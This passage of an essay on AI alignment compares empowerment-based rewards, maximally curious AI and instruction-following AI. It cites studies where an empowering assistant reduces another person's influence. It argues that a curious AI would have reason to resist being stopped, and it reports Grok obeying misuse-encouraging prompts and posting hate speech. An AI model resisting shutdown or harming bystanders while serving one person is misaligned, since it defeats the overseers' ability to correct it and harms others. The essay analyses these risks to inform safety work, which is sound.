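Some researchers have tried to direct an intrinsic drive at people without telling the AI what is good for them. They reward the AI for increasing a person's empowerment, meaning the person's influence over what happens next, instead of its own. Such an AI would unlock every door in a room for someone without needing to know which one they wanted. This resembles the idea Musk praised in December 2026 of an AI that maximises humanity's freedom of action.

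Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a programming assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. An ordinary assistant may write a whole function and guess at choices that the programmer would have liked to make. Theirs learned to write only the predictable parts and stop where the code could continue in several ways. It learned this from existing code, without anyone rating its suggestions. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong rival 78 percent of the time. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31 percent higher rate. With simulated programmers, it raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 percent compared with an assistant that had learned by imitation.

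These are good results for a small study of a single task. They also show a system treating people better because its reward, unlike ordinary curiosity rewards, depends on them. But the reward has problems when more than one person is involved. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner put an assistant in small grid worlds with two people and rewarded it for empowering one of them. The assistant could significantly reduce the other person's influence and rewards. Adding up everyone's empowerment would take everyone into account, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh one person's options against another's.

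Having more options also isn't the same as being better off. If someone wanted to get rid of their television so they could read more, an AI that maximised their empowerment might try to stop them, because they would have fewer options. People often want to close off options, for example by marrying or promising to keep a secret. Training an AI to maximise empowerment has the same problem as training it to be curious. An assistant that leaves choices to the programmer may have learned to respect people's choices, or only to stop typing when the next line is hard to predict.

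### Telling a curious AI to stop

Alexander's main alternative is to build an AI that follows instructions. Musk could order such an AI to be maximally curious, and if it started dissecting people, he could tell it to stop. Musk doesn't want to be a dictator, but if he built an AI that was only curious, he would still be choosing its goal, and he couldn't reverse that choice if it went badly.

The value of being able to stop the AI is easy to illustrate. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a curious AI turns out well, which is worth 10 points, and a 20 percent chance that it is a disaster, which costs 100. Without any way to stop it, the expected result is

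0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

If an order to stop would prevent nine disasters in ten, the expected result is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 6

so the same gamble becomes worth taking. It breaks even when the order works 60 percent of the time.

The order works only if people notice the problem in time and the AI still obeys. An AI that took "be maximally curious" as its new final goal would have a reason to resist, because being stopped would end its learning. Later instructions therefore have to override the instruction to be curious, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this in a very capable AI. But Alexander points out that developers get to practise on instruction-following models, because people use them for office work every day and faults show up while the models are still weak. It is less clear what office work a maximally curious AI would do. A somewhat more capable model that follows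 instructions could also help with safety research, while a curious one might prefer to study insects, or find making AIs unsafe just as interesting as making them safe.

Musk answers that people will lose control of AI once it is far more intelligent than they are. If he is right, the order in the example above will eventually have almost no chance of working, and only the AI's values will matter. But that makes it more important to get those values right, and being able to stop and correct early systems would help with that. Mowshowitz quotes another reply, from Rob Bensinger, that people don't have to rely on an AI's goodwill, because they can call for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

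A better objection to Alexander is that an obedient AI will also obey bad instructions. Grok 4.20 became easier to misuse as it got better at following its system prompt, which xAI describes as a side effect of the improvement. When the prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated 32 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for Grok 4.1. An AI that does whatever its owner says is only as safe as its owner, which is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic limit what their models will do, no matter who asks.

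In July 2025, Grok posted hate speech partly because it followed instructions that xAI hadn't meant to give it. xAI was then able to switch it off, find the lines responsible and remove them. Grok did nothing to prevent this, but an AI that wanted above all to keep learning would have had a reason to try.
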